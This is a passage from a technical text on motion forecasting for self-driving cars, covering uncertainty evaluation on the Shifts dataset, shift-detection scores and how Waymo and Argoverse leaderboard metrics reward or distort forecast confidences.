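A single odd scene, like the towed pickup in Phoenix, cannot show how often a forecaster's uncertainty rises in unfamiliar conditions. Measuring that requires many scenes that differ from the training data in a known way. In 2021, Malinin and colleagues released such a collection, the Shifts dataset, which has three tasks, namely weather prediction, machine translation and vehicle motion prediction. The motion data come from the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. The dataset was also the basis of a competition at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference.

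### Training in Moscow, testing elsewhere

The motion dataset contains 600,000 scenes from six places. Each scene has 5 seconds of history and 5 seconds of future, with five positions a second, so a forecast has 25 positions. The training set consists of 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain, sleet or snow. The evaluation set has 26,865 more scenes of the same kind and 9,939 shifted scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, in any weather. The development set, used for tuning, takes its shifted scenes from three other places, so tuning on shifted data does not expose a model to Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor.

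Yandex deliberately included many scenes on which its own forecaster had made mistakes. Even so, much of the traffic is easy to predict. In the evaluation data, 433,576 vehicles are tagged as stationary and 413,920 as moving forward.

The change of city stands in for differences that nobody has labelled in advance. A car's city is always known, so nobody needs a model to detect Tel Aviv itself. The city labels are therefore meant for analysis, not for building models.

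Earlier work usually judged robustness and uncertainty separately, measuring robustness by how much a model's error grew on shifted data and uncertainty estimates by how well they separated shifted cases from familiar ones. Malinin and colleagues argue that the two should be assessed together. A model's uncertainty should be low if it accurately forecasts a parked car in Tel Aviv, even though the city is unfamiliar, and high if it fails on a rare manoeuvre in Moscow, which it knows from training. They therefore test whether uncertainty is high where the error is high, using a test set that mixes familiar and shifted data.

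### An error-retention curve from five cases

The main tool is the error-retention curve. Suppose a forecaster handles five cases, A to E, with errors of 6, 4, 3, 1 and 1 m. Its uncertainty scores rank the cases B, A, D, C, E, from most to least uncertain. The evaluator replaces the forecasts with the true paths, one at a time in that order, and records the mean error over all five cases each time. A replaced forecast counts as an error of zero.

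| Forecasts kept | Cases replaced | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 3.0 m |
| 80% | B | 2.2 m |
| 60% | B, A | 1.0 m |
| 40% | B, A, D | 0.8 m |
| 20% | B, A, D, C | 0.2 m |
| 0% | All | 0 m |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the curve. In general, if $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are the errors in order of decreasing uncertainty, the height after $i$ replacements is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} e_j .$$

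The area under the curve, or R-AUC, summarizes this in one number, and lower is better. Joining the points in the example with straight lines gives an area of 1.14. Replacing the largest errors first (A, B, C, then D and E) is the best possible order and gives 0.98. A random order gives a straight line on average, with an area of 1.5, which is half the mean error.

The area depends on accuracy as well as on the order. A second forecaster whose errors are half as large in every case, but whose uncertainty scores are random, would have an expected area of 0.75. This is lower than the first forecaster's area would be even with a perfect ordering. Dividing the area by half the mean error, which is the expected area for a random order, roughly separates the two influences. The result is 0.76 for the first forecaster and 1 for the second. This ratio is still imperfect because its lowest possible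 value depends on how unequal the errors are.

The retention curve also doesn't test calibration, because it uses the uncertainty scores only to rank predictions. Multiplying every score by a thousand would leave the curve unchanged. A forecaster could have an excellent R-AUC even if its 90% regions contained the true path only half the time.

The curve is also based on the assumption that someone can supply a perfect answer whenever the model rejects a case. Malinin and colleagues describe a system in which the model consults a human, but no human knows where another car will be in 5 seconds. Most of the curve covers rejection rates far too high to be practical, and Malinin and colleagues themselves aim to reject no more than 5% of cases.

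### The baseline: several models score each other's paths

The baseline adapts Robust Imitative Planning, a planning method from *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020). The method trains an ensemble of $K$ models, each of which can generate paths and compute the probability density of any given path. In its original use, the method chose a plan that every model rated as plausible for an expert driver over one that some models rated highly but another rated very unlikely.

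Malinin and colleagues tried two types of model, or backbones, in the ensemble. The simpler one is behavioural cloning (BC), a recurrent network that steps through the future and outputs a Gaussian for each next position. The Deep Imitative Model (DIM) also works step by step, but it uses a normalizing flow, a learned transformation that turns random noise into a path. With five models, a forecast for one vehicle proceeds as follows:

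1. Each model generates 10 paths, which gives 50 candidates.
2. Every model computes the log-density of every candidate, which gives 250 numbers.
3. The average of a candidate's five log-densities is its score.
4. The five candidates with the highest scores become the forecast. A softmax turns their scores into confidences $c_1, \dots, c_5$ that sum to 1.
5. The average of those five scores, with its sign reversed, is the uncertainty $U$ of the whole request.

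In symbols, with $q_k$ for the density under model $k$ and $\hat y^{\,d}$ for the $d$-th selected path,

$$U = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k(\hat y^{\,d} \mid x) .$$

$U$ is high when even the best paths have a low density. This happens when the models' predictions differ, and also when every model spreads its density over many possible paths.

### What the corrected NLL corrects

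The main error measure is a "corrected" negative log-likelihood, or cNLL. It places a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m around every predicted position, weights the paths by their confidences, and subtracts a constant:

$$\text{cNLL} = -\ln \sum_{d} c_d \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal N(y_t;\, \hat y_t^{\,d}, I) \;-\; T \ln 2\pi .$$

Malinin and colleagues chose a likelihood-based metric, cNLL, because a confidence-weighted average distance gives a good score to a path up the middle at a T-junction, where a vehicle can only turn left or right. On cNLL, where lower is better, that path scores about 51, while predicting the two correct paths scores about 1.

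The correction shifts only the zero point. A two-dimensional Gaussian of this width has a peak density of $1/2\pi$, so a perfect path of 25 positions would have an NLL of $25 \ln 2\pi$, or about 46. Subtracting this constant moves the minimum to zero, which is necessary for a retention curve because replaced forecasts count as zero.

Fixing the width gives the score a lower bound, which an ordinary path NLL lacks. But the widths the forecaster predicts then have no effect on the score, so cNLL doesn't measure whether they are right. For a single path, the formula reduces to half the sum of squared distances from the true positions. A forecast that is off by 1 m at every step scores 12.5, and one off by 4 m at every step scores 200, so a few large misses can dominate the average.

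### Larger errors, almost the same uncertainty

The table gives the evaluation results for ensembles of five.

| Measure | BC | DIM |
|---|---|---|
| cNLL, Moscow | 57.75 | 51.19 |
| cNLL, shifted cities | 95.00 | 78.85 |
| cNLL, all | 65.20 | 56.73 |
| minADE, Moscow | 0.777 m | 0.728 m |
| minADE, shifted cities | 1.014 m | 0.918 m |
| R-AUC on cNLL, all | 10.57 | 15.16 |
| ROC-AUC for detecting shift | 52.1% | 50.9% |

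Both models do worse in the new cities. For BC, cNLL rises by 64% and minADE by 31%. cNLL rises more at least partly because it squares errors, which gives the largest ones more weight.

DIM has the better cNLL, but BC has the better retention area. A random order would have given areas of 32.6 for BC and 28.4 for DIM. BC's actual area is 32% of its random value and DIM's is 53%, so BC's uncertainty scores rank the errors much better. Going from one model to an ensemble of five cut BC's area from 12.91 to 10.57 but raised DIM's from 14.32 to 15.16.

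The gap nearly disappears when 95% of forecasts are kept, which Malinin and colleagues consider a realistic operating point. They count a forecast as acceptable if its cNLL is 25 or less and use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well low uncertainty identifies the acceptable ones. At 95% retention, BC scores 89.7% and DIM 88.9%.

BC also ranks errors nearly as well in new cities as in Moscow. Its retention area is 9.20 on the Moscow scenes and 16.85 on the shifted ones, or 32% and 35% of the areas that random ranking would give. Most of the increase in area therefore comes from larger errors.

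The models' uncertainty scores detected the shift at close to chance level. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted case has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen Moscow case, so 50% is chance. The single models and five-member ensembles in the main comparison reached between 50.9% and 52.8%. On the development set, the BC ensemble reached 49.2%, slightly below chance.

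The other two tasks in Shifts gave much better results. In translation, the training data were mostly news and parliamentary text and the shifted data were Reddit comments, and an ensemble's uncertainty distinguished the two with a ROC-AUC of 80%. In weather prediction, the shift was to colder climates and a later part of the year. Measures of epistemic uncertainty reached 78% to 80% for temperature and almost 84% for precipitation. But $U$ combines model disagreement with ordinary ambiguity, so its closest counterpart in the temperature task is the total variance, which reached only 66%. The 52% for $U$ is therefore more fairly compared with that 66% than with the 80% for epistemic measures. The contrast with translation remains strong, because the 80% there also came from a measure of total uncertainty.

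### Does ambiguity hide the shift?

Malinin and colleagues suggest that detection may have failed because of "significant data uncertainty in all cases". Drivers' intentions are unknown in both Moscow and Tel Aviv, so $U$ may be high in both cities. Suppose all five models assign a log-density of −60 to a path at a busy, familiar junction, but assign −10, −30, −50, −70 and −90 to a path in an unfamiliar scene. The average is −60 for the junction and −50 for the unfamiliar scene, so $U$ is higher for the junction, although the models' log-densities differ only for the unfamiliar scene.

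If this explanation is right, a score based on disagreement between models should work better. The original version of the method detected shift with such a score, the variance of the log-density across models, $\text{Var}_k[\log q_k(y \mid x)]$, which is zero for the junction and large for the unfamiliar scene. Filos and colleagues trained driving agents in one simulated town, tested them on unfamiliar roads such as roundabouts and hills, and collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash. Four seconds before the crash, the variance was a useful warning, but the negative log-likelihood of a single DIM was not. The weather results also support this explanation.

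Results on the Shifts motion data are less favourable to the explanation. *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) describes the entry that came second in the competition. The entry used the variance of a Gaussian process as its uncertainty measure. This variance should grow as an input moves away from the training data, however ambiguous the scene is. The measure's ROC-AUC was 54.0%.

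Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, then compared several scores on one forecaster. The forecaster's encoder, a part of its network, summarises each vehicle's situation as 128 numbers, called features. One score, error regression, uses a small network trained to predict the forecast's error from these features. Another, feature density, fits a Gaussian mixture to the features of the Moscow scenes and measures how improbable a new case is under it. They computed retention areas on the confidence-weighted average distance error, for which a random order gives 0.536 and a perfect one 0.190.

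| Score | ROC-AUC for shift | R-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under the forecast mixture | 50.3% | 0.244 |
| Error regression | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Gaussian process variance | 52.6% | 0.265 |
| Average path confidence | 54.6% | 0.440 |
| Feature density | 56.8% | 0.440 |

Error regression comes close to the perfect order but barely detects the shift. This suggests that the size of an error is weak evidence of which city it came from. The forecaster's weighted error was 1.03 m in Moscow and 1.23 m in the shifted cities, a small difference compared with the gap in error between a parked car and a turning one. A score that tracks error well will therefore detect this shift poorly, even if it is an excellent uncertainty estimate. Feature density is the best shift detector in the table, but it ranks errors poorly. Wiederer and colleagues concluded that a car needs separate modules for estimating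 error and detecting shift.

The form of the inputs probably matters too. A translation model receives slang and misspellings directly, while a motion forecaster receives positions, speeds and lanes. In that form, a car following a lane in Ann Arbor may look much like one in Moscow. Rain isn't among the inputs, so it can affect them only through how vehicles move.

Ambiguity is therefore at most part of the explanation. The most direct test would apply the variance score of Filos and colleagues to the Shifts ensembles. Malinin and colleagues instead reported two scores, the mean and the mean minus the standard deviation. For the five-member BC ensemble, the second score reached 51.4%, no better than the mean.

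### Progress in accuracy or in uncertainty?

The competition ranked entries by R-AUC on cNLL, which can improve through better forecasts alone. Pustynnikov and Eremeev entered a network that represents lanes and past paths as a graph, and they trained it to minimise cNLL itself. It reached a cNLL of 15.6 and an R-AUC of 2.62, both about a quarter of the BC ensemble's values. Its R-AUC was 34% of the area a random order would give, compared with 32% for the BC ensemble. By this rough measure, the whole improvement in R-AUC came from better forecasts, and the ordering of the errors was no better than the baseline's.

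Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, tried to improve the ordering directly by adding a second term to the training loss. Each training example falls into one of four classes, according to whether its error is low or high and whether the model is certain or uncertain. Two of the classes are desirable: low error with certainty (LC) and high error with uncertainty (HU). The other two are low error with uncertainty (LU) and high error with certainty (HC). The extra loss grows as the desirable share shrinks:

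$$L = -\log \frac{n_{LC} + n_{HU}}{n_{LC} + n_{LU} + n_{HC} + n_{HU}} .$$

Training requires a smooth function, but counts change in jumps, so Kose and colleagues replace each count with a sum of weights. For example, an LC case with error $e$ and certainty $c$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, contributes $(1-\tanh e)\,c$.

The first version improved the ordering but reduced accuracy. For a single BC model, R-AUC on the weighted distance fell from 0.416 to 0.355, while the weighted distance rose from 1.48 to 1.88 m. Counting LC cases three times lowered R-AUC further, to 0.330, and brought the distance back down to 1.46 m. The correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.482 to 0.565. DIM improved similarly, with R-AUC falling from 0.411 to 0.323.

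The gain for BC is hard to interpret because the starting point was weak. Malinin and colleagues reported an R-AUC of 0.268 on the development set and 0.293 on the evaluation set for a single BC model trained without the extra loss. Both are better than the improved 0.330. The result for DIM is more convincing because its starting value was close to the 0.419 they reported on the development set.

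The method also needs hand-set thresholds for low error and for certainty, and a weight for the extra loss, which must all be chosen again for each new task. Kose and colleagues call the resulting models well calibrated, by which they mean that uncertainty correlates with error. They did not test whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and they did not report ROC-AUC for detecting the shifted cities.

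### Detecting shift by forecasting the past

The largest advance in shift detection came in April 2026. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) builds on the observation that a network's training loss tends to have unusual gradients on unfamiliar inputs. The gradient shows how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the case. Computing it normally requires the true future, which a car on the road doesn't have.

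Their solution is to forecast something that has already happened. They keep the encoder of a trained forecaster fixed and train a new decoder, the part that produces paths, to predict the second half of a vehicle's observed history from the first half. On Shifts, that means predicting 13 known positions from the 12 before them, after stretching both halves to the lengths the network expects. The car has already seen both halves, so it can compute the loss $\mathcal L_{\text{past}}$ immediately. The shift score is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to $h$, the input to the decoder's last layer:

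$$S = \lVert \nabla_{h}\, \mathcal L_{\text{past}} \rVert_2 .$$

This score reached a ROC-AUC of 71.0% on Shifts. De Vita and colleagues compare it with the feature-density method's 56.8%, although a variant of that method with a fixed forecast width had reached 59.3%. The encoder came from the same earlier forecaster, so its features evidently contained information about the shift that the older scores did not capture.

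It is less clear how the gradient extracts this information. The loss itself was almost useless as a score, at 51%, so vehicles in the new cities were not simply harder to forecast. The choice of layer also matters. The gradient with respect to the encoder's features gave 60%, and the gradient with respect to all the parameters gave 59%.

A ROC-AUC of 71% is also far too low for a usable alarm. If the scores in familiar and shifted scenes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raised false alarms in 5% of familiar scenes would catch only about 19% of shifted ones.

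The method did better in a driving simulator, where it had to distinguish episodes that ended in a collision from safe episodes, one second before impact. It reached 96.1% at intersections, compared with 67.9% for the best alternative, and took 3 to 4 milliseconds per step. However, predicting a collision is a different task from detecting a change of city, and one second leaves little time to brake.

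On a third dataset, Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues removed certain manoeuvres from the training data and treated these as the shift. They report a ROC-AUC of 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for high speeds. But the unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern on Shifts. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training had not converged properly after they removed so much data. Whatever the cause, a car's designers would not know in advance whether an unknown kind of shift would produce high or low scores.

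De Vita and colleagues did not test whether the gradient score ranks forecasts by their error. This gap is important because feature density was the best shift detector of its time but among the worst scores at finding bad forecasts. A car that slowed down whenever the gradient was large might slow down in many unfamiliar scenes that it forecasts well, and still drive at full speed into a familiar scene that it forecasts badly.

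## The Waymo and Argoverse leaderboards: what forecast scores reward

Researchers mostly compare motion forecasters on two public leaderboards, which rank entries on test data whose true futures are hidden from entrants. Waymo runs one, and the other uses Argoverse 2, a dataset built at the self-driving company Argo AI. The dataset has 250,000 driving scenarios from six US cities, each with 5 seconds of history and 6 seconds to forecast (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, *Argoverse 2*, 2023).

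On both leaderboards, a forecaster submits up to six paths per agent ($K = 6$), each with a confidence. Developers tune their models to the scores, so it matters whether reporting honest probabilities gives the best score. The table lists the main scores and how each treats confidences.

| Score | What it measures | Use of confidences | Is honesty the best strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| minFDE | Distance from the true endpoint to the closest predicted one | None | Makes no difference |
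| Miss rate | Share of agents with no predicted endpoint near the true one | None | Makes no difference |
| Brier-minFDE (ranks Argoverse 2) | minFDE plus a penalty for low confidence in the closest path | The closest path's confidence | With two modes, yes; with more, usually not |
| Soft mAP (ranks Waymo) | How far paths that hit are ranked above paths that miss | Their order only | Not always |

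### Distances and misses

minFDE ignores the confidence a forecaster assigns to each path, so it cannot reward accurate confidences. If a car at a T-junction turns left 90% of the time, a forecaster that assigns 90% to the left path and 10% to the right gets the same score as one that assigns 50% to each of the same paths.

The score also favours forecasts that are more varied than the truth. Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, prove that scores based on the closest of several random draws are generally improper. At the T-junction, let a forecaster draw six paths at random, each going left with probability $q$. If only the side matters, its expected error is proportional to

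$$0.9\,(1-q)^6 + 0.1\,q^6 ,$$

which is lowest at $q \approx 0.61$. The true 90% would too often produce six left turns and no right turn. With two draws the best $q$ is the honest one, and as the number of draws grows it approaches one half.

Miss rate replaces the distance with a yes-or-no test, so a few very large errors cannot dominate it as they can dominate an average distance. On Argoverse 2, a forecast is a miss if none of its endpoints lies within 2 m of the true one. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* instead uses a rectangle aligned with the agent's heading, which grows with the forecast horizon and the agent's starting speed. For an agent that starts at 11 m/s or more, Ettinger and colleagues allow an error of 1 m sideways and 2 m lengthways at 3 seconds, rising to 3 m and 6 m at 8 seconds. The limits are smaller for slower agents, down to half these values below 1.4 m/s.

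Scoring only the closest of six paths also makes a forecaster look much more accurate than its top-ranked path is. BANet, which won the 2022 Argoverse 2 challenge, had a minFDE of 1.36 m with six paths. Its top-ranked path ended 4.61 m from the true endpoint on average and missed in 60% of cases. No one knows in advance which of the six paths will be closest, so a planner has to rely on the confidence assigned to each.

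### Brier-minFDE: a penalty that favours overconfidence

Argoverse 2 therefore ranks entries by a score that includes a confidence. As *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024) sets out, the score is

$$\text{Brier-minFDE} = \text{minFDE} + (1-p)^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the confidence of the path with the closest endpoint. *Foresight in Motion* (2025) gives the same definition and argues that accurate confidences are crucial for safe planning. The scoring code rescales each agent's confidences to sum to 1. Without that step, a forecaster could state 1 for every path and never pay a penalty.

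The penalty changed the order of the leaderboard. In a snapshot from December 2022, the GANet entry without an ensemble had the lowest minFDE, 1.34 m, but ranked third on Brier-minFDE with 1.96. BANet ranked first with 1.92. Subtracting minFDE from Brier-minFDE gives an average penalty of 0.62 for GANet and 0.56 for BANet. Assigning equal confidence to all six forecasts would have given a penalty of $(5/6)^2$, or 0.69.

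A lower penalty does not have to mean more honest confidences, however. Take three possible futures with true odds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a forecaster that already has one path on each. The positions are fixed, so only the confidences $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ remain to be chosen. The expected penalty is

$$0.5\,(1-p_1)^2 + 0.3\,(1-p_2)^2 + 0.2\,(1-p_3)^2, \qquad p_1+p_2+p_3 = 1 .$$

Write $\pi_i$ for the true odds. Shifting a little confidence from one mode to another lowers the total unless $\pi_i(1-p_i)$ is the same for all three modes. Call this common value $c$, so that $1-p_i = c/\pi_i$. The three terms $1-p_i$ must add up to 2, which gives

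$$c = \frac{2}{1/0.5 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.2} \approx 0.194 .$$

The best confidences are therefore 0.613, 0.355 and 0.032. Their average penalty is 0.387, compared with 0.400 for the true probabilities. A forecaster scores better by overstating the two likelier futures and nearly ruling out the third, even though it happens one time in five.

The cause is that Argoverse 2 keeps only the Brier score's term for the mode that occurred. The full Brier score, which is proper, also adds the squared confidence on every mode that did not occur. With two modes the omission is harmless, because the omitted term equals the one that remains. The expected penalty is then $\pi(1-p)^2 + (1-\pi)p^2$, which is lowest when the reported confidence $p$ equals the true probability $\pi$.

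More modes make the distortion worse. With true probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, the same calculation gives the last mode a negative confidence, which is not allowed. If that mode is set to zero and the calculation is repeated for the other five, the two modes at 0.10 also fall below zero. The best permitted values are 0.647, 0.294, 0.059 and three zeros. Reporting these instead of the true probabilities cuts the expected penalty from 0.588 to 0.532, a saving larger than the gap between first and third place in the 2022 snapshot. A planner that treated the zeros as true probabilities would make no allowance for futures that together occur a quarter of the time.

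### Soft mAP: the order of the confidences

Waymo's ranking score, soft mean average precision, comes from object detection in images. For each type of road user, Waymo computes it as follows:

1. Sort the agents into eight buckets by the shape of their true path, such as straight, left, left U-turn or stationary.
2. In each bucket, list the predicted paths of all agents in order of confidence.
3. Mark a path as a hit if it ends inside the window around the true position. If several of an agent's paths do, only the most confident one counts.
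4. Go down the list and record precision, the share of listed paths that are hits, and recall, the share of agents hit so far.
5. Take the area under the curve of precision against recall, and average it over the buckets.

The leaderboard then averages the results over the three time points (3, 5 and 8 seconds) and the types of road user. Plain mAP counts an agent's additional paths inside the window as errors, while soft mAP ignores them.

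Here is the calculation for a bucket with two cars and two paths each.

| Confidence | Car | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | Hit | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | B | Miss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | B | Hit | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| 0.1 | A | Miss | 2/4 | 2/2 |

At each recall, the standard calculation uses the highest precision at that or any higher recall. Precision is therefore 1 for the first half of the curve and 2/3 for the second, and the area is 0.83.

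Ettinger and colleagues introduced mAP because minADE "artificially improves" as a forecaster returns more paths. In their experiment, minADE kept falling as they allowed more predictions, while mAP peaked at three paths for the shorter horizons and at six for 8 seconds. Waymo explains that only the relative ranking of the confidences affects mAP and that they need not sum to 1. Halving all four confidences in the example would therefore leave the score unchanged. This means mAP does not measure calibration, although Ettinger and colleagues wrote that it does so by design. Like the retention curve in Shifts, it does not show whether predictions given 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time or 45% of the time.

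Ranking paths by their true probabilities doesn't always give the best score, because rare manoeuvres have the same weight as common ones. Suppose 1,000 cars turn left and 10 make a left U-turn. At the time of the forecast, 100 of these cars looked alike, of which 90 then turned left and 10 made the U-turn. An honest forecaster gives each of the 100 a left turn at 0.9 and a U-turn at 0.1, and gives the other 910 a single left turn at 1. Assume each path is accurate if the car makes that manoeuvre. The average precision is then 1 in the left-turn bucket but only 0.5 in the U-turn bucket, where the 10 misses rank above the 10 hits. Swapping the two confidences for the 100 ambiguous cars raises the U-turn bucket to 1 and lowers the left-turn bucket only to 0.993, because most of its cars were never in doubt. The average of the two buckets rises from 0.75 to almost 1, although the forecaster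 now ranks the less likely future first for those 100 cars.

The equal weights were deliberate, because an average over all cars would barely change if a forecaster failed at U-turns. But they also mean that a planner cannot directly use a confidence tuned for this leaderboard as a probability.

### How training follows the scores

Distance scores and window scores reward different sets of paths. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) explain in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* that putting several paths close together in the most likely mode improves minFDE, because one of them is then likely to land very near the truth. Under soft mAP, a second path in the same window adds nothing to the score, so it is better to spread the paths out.

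Forecasters built for distance scores usually use winner-takes-all training. The network outputs six paths, but only the error of the path closest to the true one enters the position loss, so the update moves that path towards the truth and leaves the positions of the other five alone. Pulling all six towards every outcome would instead move them all to the average, up the middle of the T-junction. A separate loss usually trains the confidences.

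Winner-takes-all training does not reproduce the true distribution. Suppose 90% of cars end somewhere on a 12 m stretch to the left and 10% on a 12 m stretch to the right, spread evenly within each. If $n$ well-placed endpoints cover a stretch, the average distance to the nearest one is $3/n$ metres. With six endpoints in total, the best division is four on the left and two on the right, which gives an expected error of 0.825 m, compared with 0.84 m for five and one. The left side is nine times as likely but gets only twice as many paths. Shahroudi and colleagues describe a general result by Thiede and Brahma from 2019. With very many samples, the density learned from this kind of loss is roughly the square root of the true density, rescaled, so a place nine times as likely as another gets about three times the density.

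The predicted widths can also be wrong. In one Waymo scene that Knoche and colleagues show, going straight and turning right were much more likely than turning left. The winner-takes-all model placed all its modes on the two likelier manoeuvres and covered the left turn by making those modes very wide, which put probability in places where no car was likely to go.

Forecasters built for Waymo's ranking often produce 64 candidate paths and reduce them to six by non-maximum suppression. This keeps the path with the highest confidence, deletes its close neighbours, and repeats until it has kept six. Some developers vary the deletion radius with the length of the predicted path, which approximates Waymo's speed-dependent windows. Suppression improves coverage but discards information about the distribution. If three neighbouring candidates each had a confidence of 0.2, the one that is kept may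 still have a confidence of 0.2, although the three together had a probability of 0.6.

The forecaster IMPACT shows this trade-off on Waymo's test set. Its end-to-end version, trained to output its paths directly, has a minFDE of 1.05 m and a soft mAP of 0.443. The version with suppression has a better soft mAP, 0.472, but a worse minFDE, 1.15 m.

### Train for the distribution, then choose the paths

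Knoche and colleagues propose that a forecaster should learn the best predictive distribution it can, and that a separate, fixed procedure, which they call a policy, should then pick the six paths that score best if that distribution is true. An earlier forecaster called HOME worked similarly, but its selection rules were tied to its own grid of endpoint probabilities. HOME also optimised miss rate with circles of 1.8 m instead of the official 2 m, because that gave better results.

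The policy for minFDE draws 3,000 endpoints $y^{(m)}$ from the forecast and looks for the six points $a_1, \dots, a_6$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{3000}\sum_{m=1}^{3000} \min_k \lVert a_k - y^{(m)} \rVert .$$

It starts from six of the samples, improves them by gradient descent, and keeps the best of ten attempts. The policy for soft mAP and miss rate treats every sample as a possible true trajectory with a window around it. It picks the sample that falls inside the most windows, removes those windows, and repeats until it has six. Each pick's confidence is the share of windows it newly covers. Because these confidences are undistorted estimates of the chance of a hit, the policy doesn't exploit the unequal bucket sizes.

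Knoche and colleagues tested the idea on DONUT, a forecaster of their own that had led on Argoverse 2. They compared its winner-takes-all training with two versions trained on NLL. With $\pi_k$ for the weight of mode $k$ and $p_{kt}$ for its density at step $t$, the path-wise version minimises

$$-\log \sum_k \pi_k \prod_t p_{kt}(y_t) ,$$

so each mode is a complete path. The step-wise version gives every step its own weights $\pi_{kt}$:

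$$-\sum_t \log \sum_k \pi_{kt}\, p_{kt}(y_t) .$$

The table compares the paths each model outputs directly with those the matching policy selects, on Waymo's validation set.

| Training | minFDE, direct | minFDE, policy | Soft mAP, direct | Soft mAP, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 1.0520 m | 1.0824 m | 0.343 | 0.476 |
| Path-wise NLL | 1.0874 m | 1.0374 m | 0.340 | 0.492 |
| Step-wise NLL | 1.2236 m | 1.0200 m | 0.360 | 0.508 |

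On direct output, the winner-takes-all model has the best minFDE and the step-wise model has the worst. Applying the policy reverses that order. A developer who compared only direct minFDE would have discarded the step-wise model, which has the most useful distribution.

On the test set, a step-wise model with a more flexible error shape had the best soft mAP in the comparison (0.502) when the window policy picked six paths from its forecast, and the best minFDE (1.03 m) when the distance policy picked them. The comparison included ensembles but left out methods that use extra training data or lidar. Each policy did badly on the other score, with a minFDE of 1.33 m for the window policy and a soft mAP of 0.165 for the distance policy. Both policies used the same network weights, so these differences come only from how the six paths were picked.

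### Why optimisation can make a score worse

The policy raised the winner-takes-all model's minFDE from 1.0520 to 1.0824 m. This would be surprising if the model's distribution were right. Let $a$ be the six points with the lowest expected minFDE under the forecast distribution $F$. If outcomes really follow $F$, then for any other six points $b$,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim F}\bigl[\min_k \lVert y-a_k\rVert\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb E_{y\sim F}\bigl[\min_k \lVert y-b_k\rVert\bigr] .$$

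The endpoints that the model outputs directly are one choice of $b$. If outcomes followed $F$, these endpoints could beat $a$ on real data only through sampling noise or imperfect optimisation. The 3 cm deterioration is small, but it was about the same for all three error shapes that Knoche and colleagues tried. The same optimiser improved the results of both NLL models, so a weak search is unlikely to explain the deterioration.

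QCNet, another forecaster designed for Argoverse 2, failed much more clearly. In one configuration, its minFDE rose from 1.3416 to 2.9618 m. Knoche and colleagues attribute this to how QCNet represents errors, as a spread along two axes fixed by the agent's last observed heading. On a curve, the car's heading changes, so a long, narrow error region along the new heading doesn't fit those axes. The network compensates by making the region wider and rounder. The policy then spreads its six endpoints over areas where cars seldom go, leaving fewer near the true endpoint. Window scores worsened less because most of the probability still lay near the centre of each mode, and QCNet's mAP even improved under the window policy.

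This account is plausible, but Knoche and colleagues did not test it by retraining QCNet with axes that turn with the road. They did use such axes in DONUT.

A score that gets worse in this test shows that the distribution is wrong, but one that improves does not show that it is right, since many different distributions lead to the same six points. For example, the winner-takes-all model's soft mAP rose from 0.343 to 0.476 under the window policy, although the distance policy had exposed a fault. Knoche and colleagues describe their NLL models as better calibrated, but their evidence is leaderboard scores, not coverage rates or reliability diagrams.

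### The case for simple scores

The existing scores have advantages, and Knoche and colleagues keep them. minFDE is in metres, so readers can easily compare it with the width of a lane. It needs only a list of paths, so it can be used to compare a network that outputs no probability density with one that outputs a full mixture. It also avoids NLL's sensitivity to a few parked cars.

Simplicity also attracts entrants. Wilson and colleagues credit much of the first Argoverse dataset's success to its ease of use, and they count more than 2,700 submissions from nearly 260 teams over three competitions. Those entries are comparable because everyone computes the score in the same way. Proper scores for whole paths exist, including the energy score, which Shahroudi and colleagues recommend and weather forecasters already use. But a developer couldn't work out from the energy score alone how many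 metres off the forecast was.

The policies take about 0.03 seconds per scene to optimise soft mAP and 0.26 seconds to optimise minFDE, and they are meant for evaluation, not for use in a car. The paths they select may not be drivable, because Waymo evaluates these scores at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, so the policies optimise each moment separately and then join the resulting points by rank. A path can therefore be on the left at 3 seconds and on the right at 5. Neither minFDE nor soft mAP penalises this, and the entry with the record soft mAP was built this way.

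The comparison of training methods has the same limitation. The step-wise loss evaluates each time step separately, so its success shows that the marginal distributions at the tested times are useful, but not that the model captures which positions belong to the same trajectory. The study also forecasts each agent separately, whereas Waymo's Interaction Prediction challenge covers pairs of agents and a later Waymo challenge covers whole scenes.

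All the reported results come from Waymo's data. In preliminary experiments on Argoverse 2, the step-wise model tended to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training scenes that did not carry over to new ones. Knoche and colleagues suspect that the cause is the extra freedom of separate weights at every step. They also did not provide a policy for Brier-minFDE, the score that ranks Argoverse 2. Such a policy would have to report inflated confidences, such as 0.613 for a future with a 50% chance, even if the underlying distribution were correct.

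## Gaussian forecasters: learning the size and shape of the error

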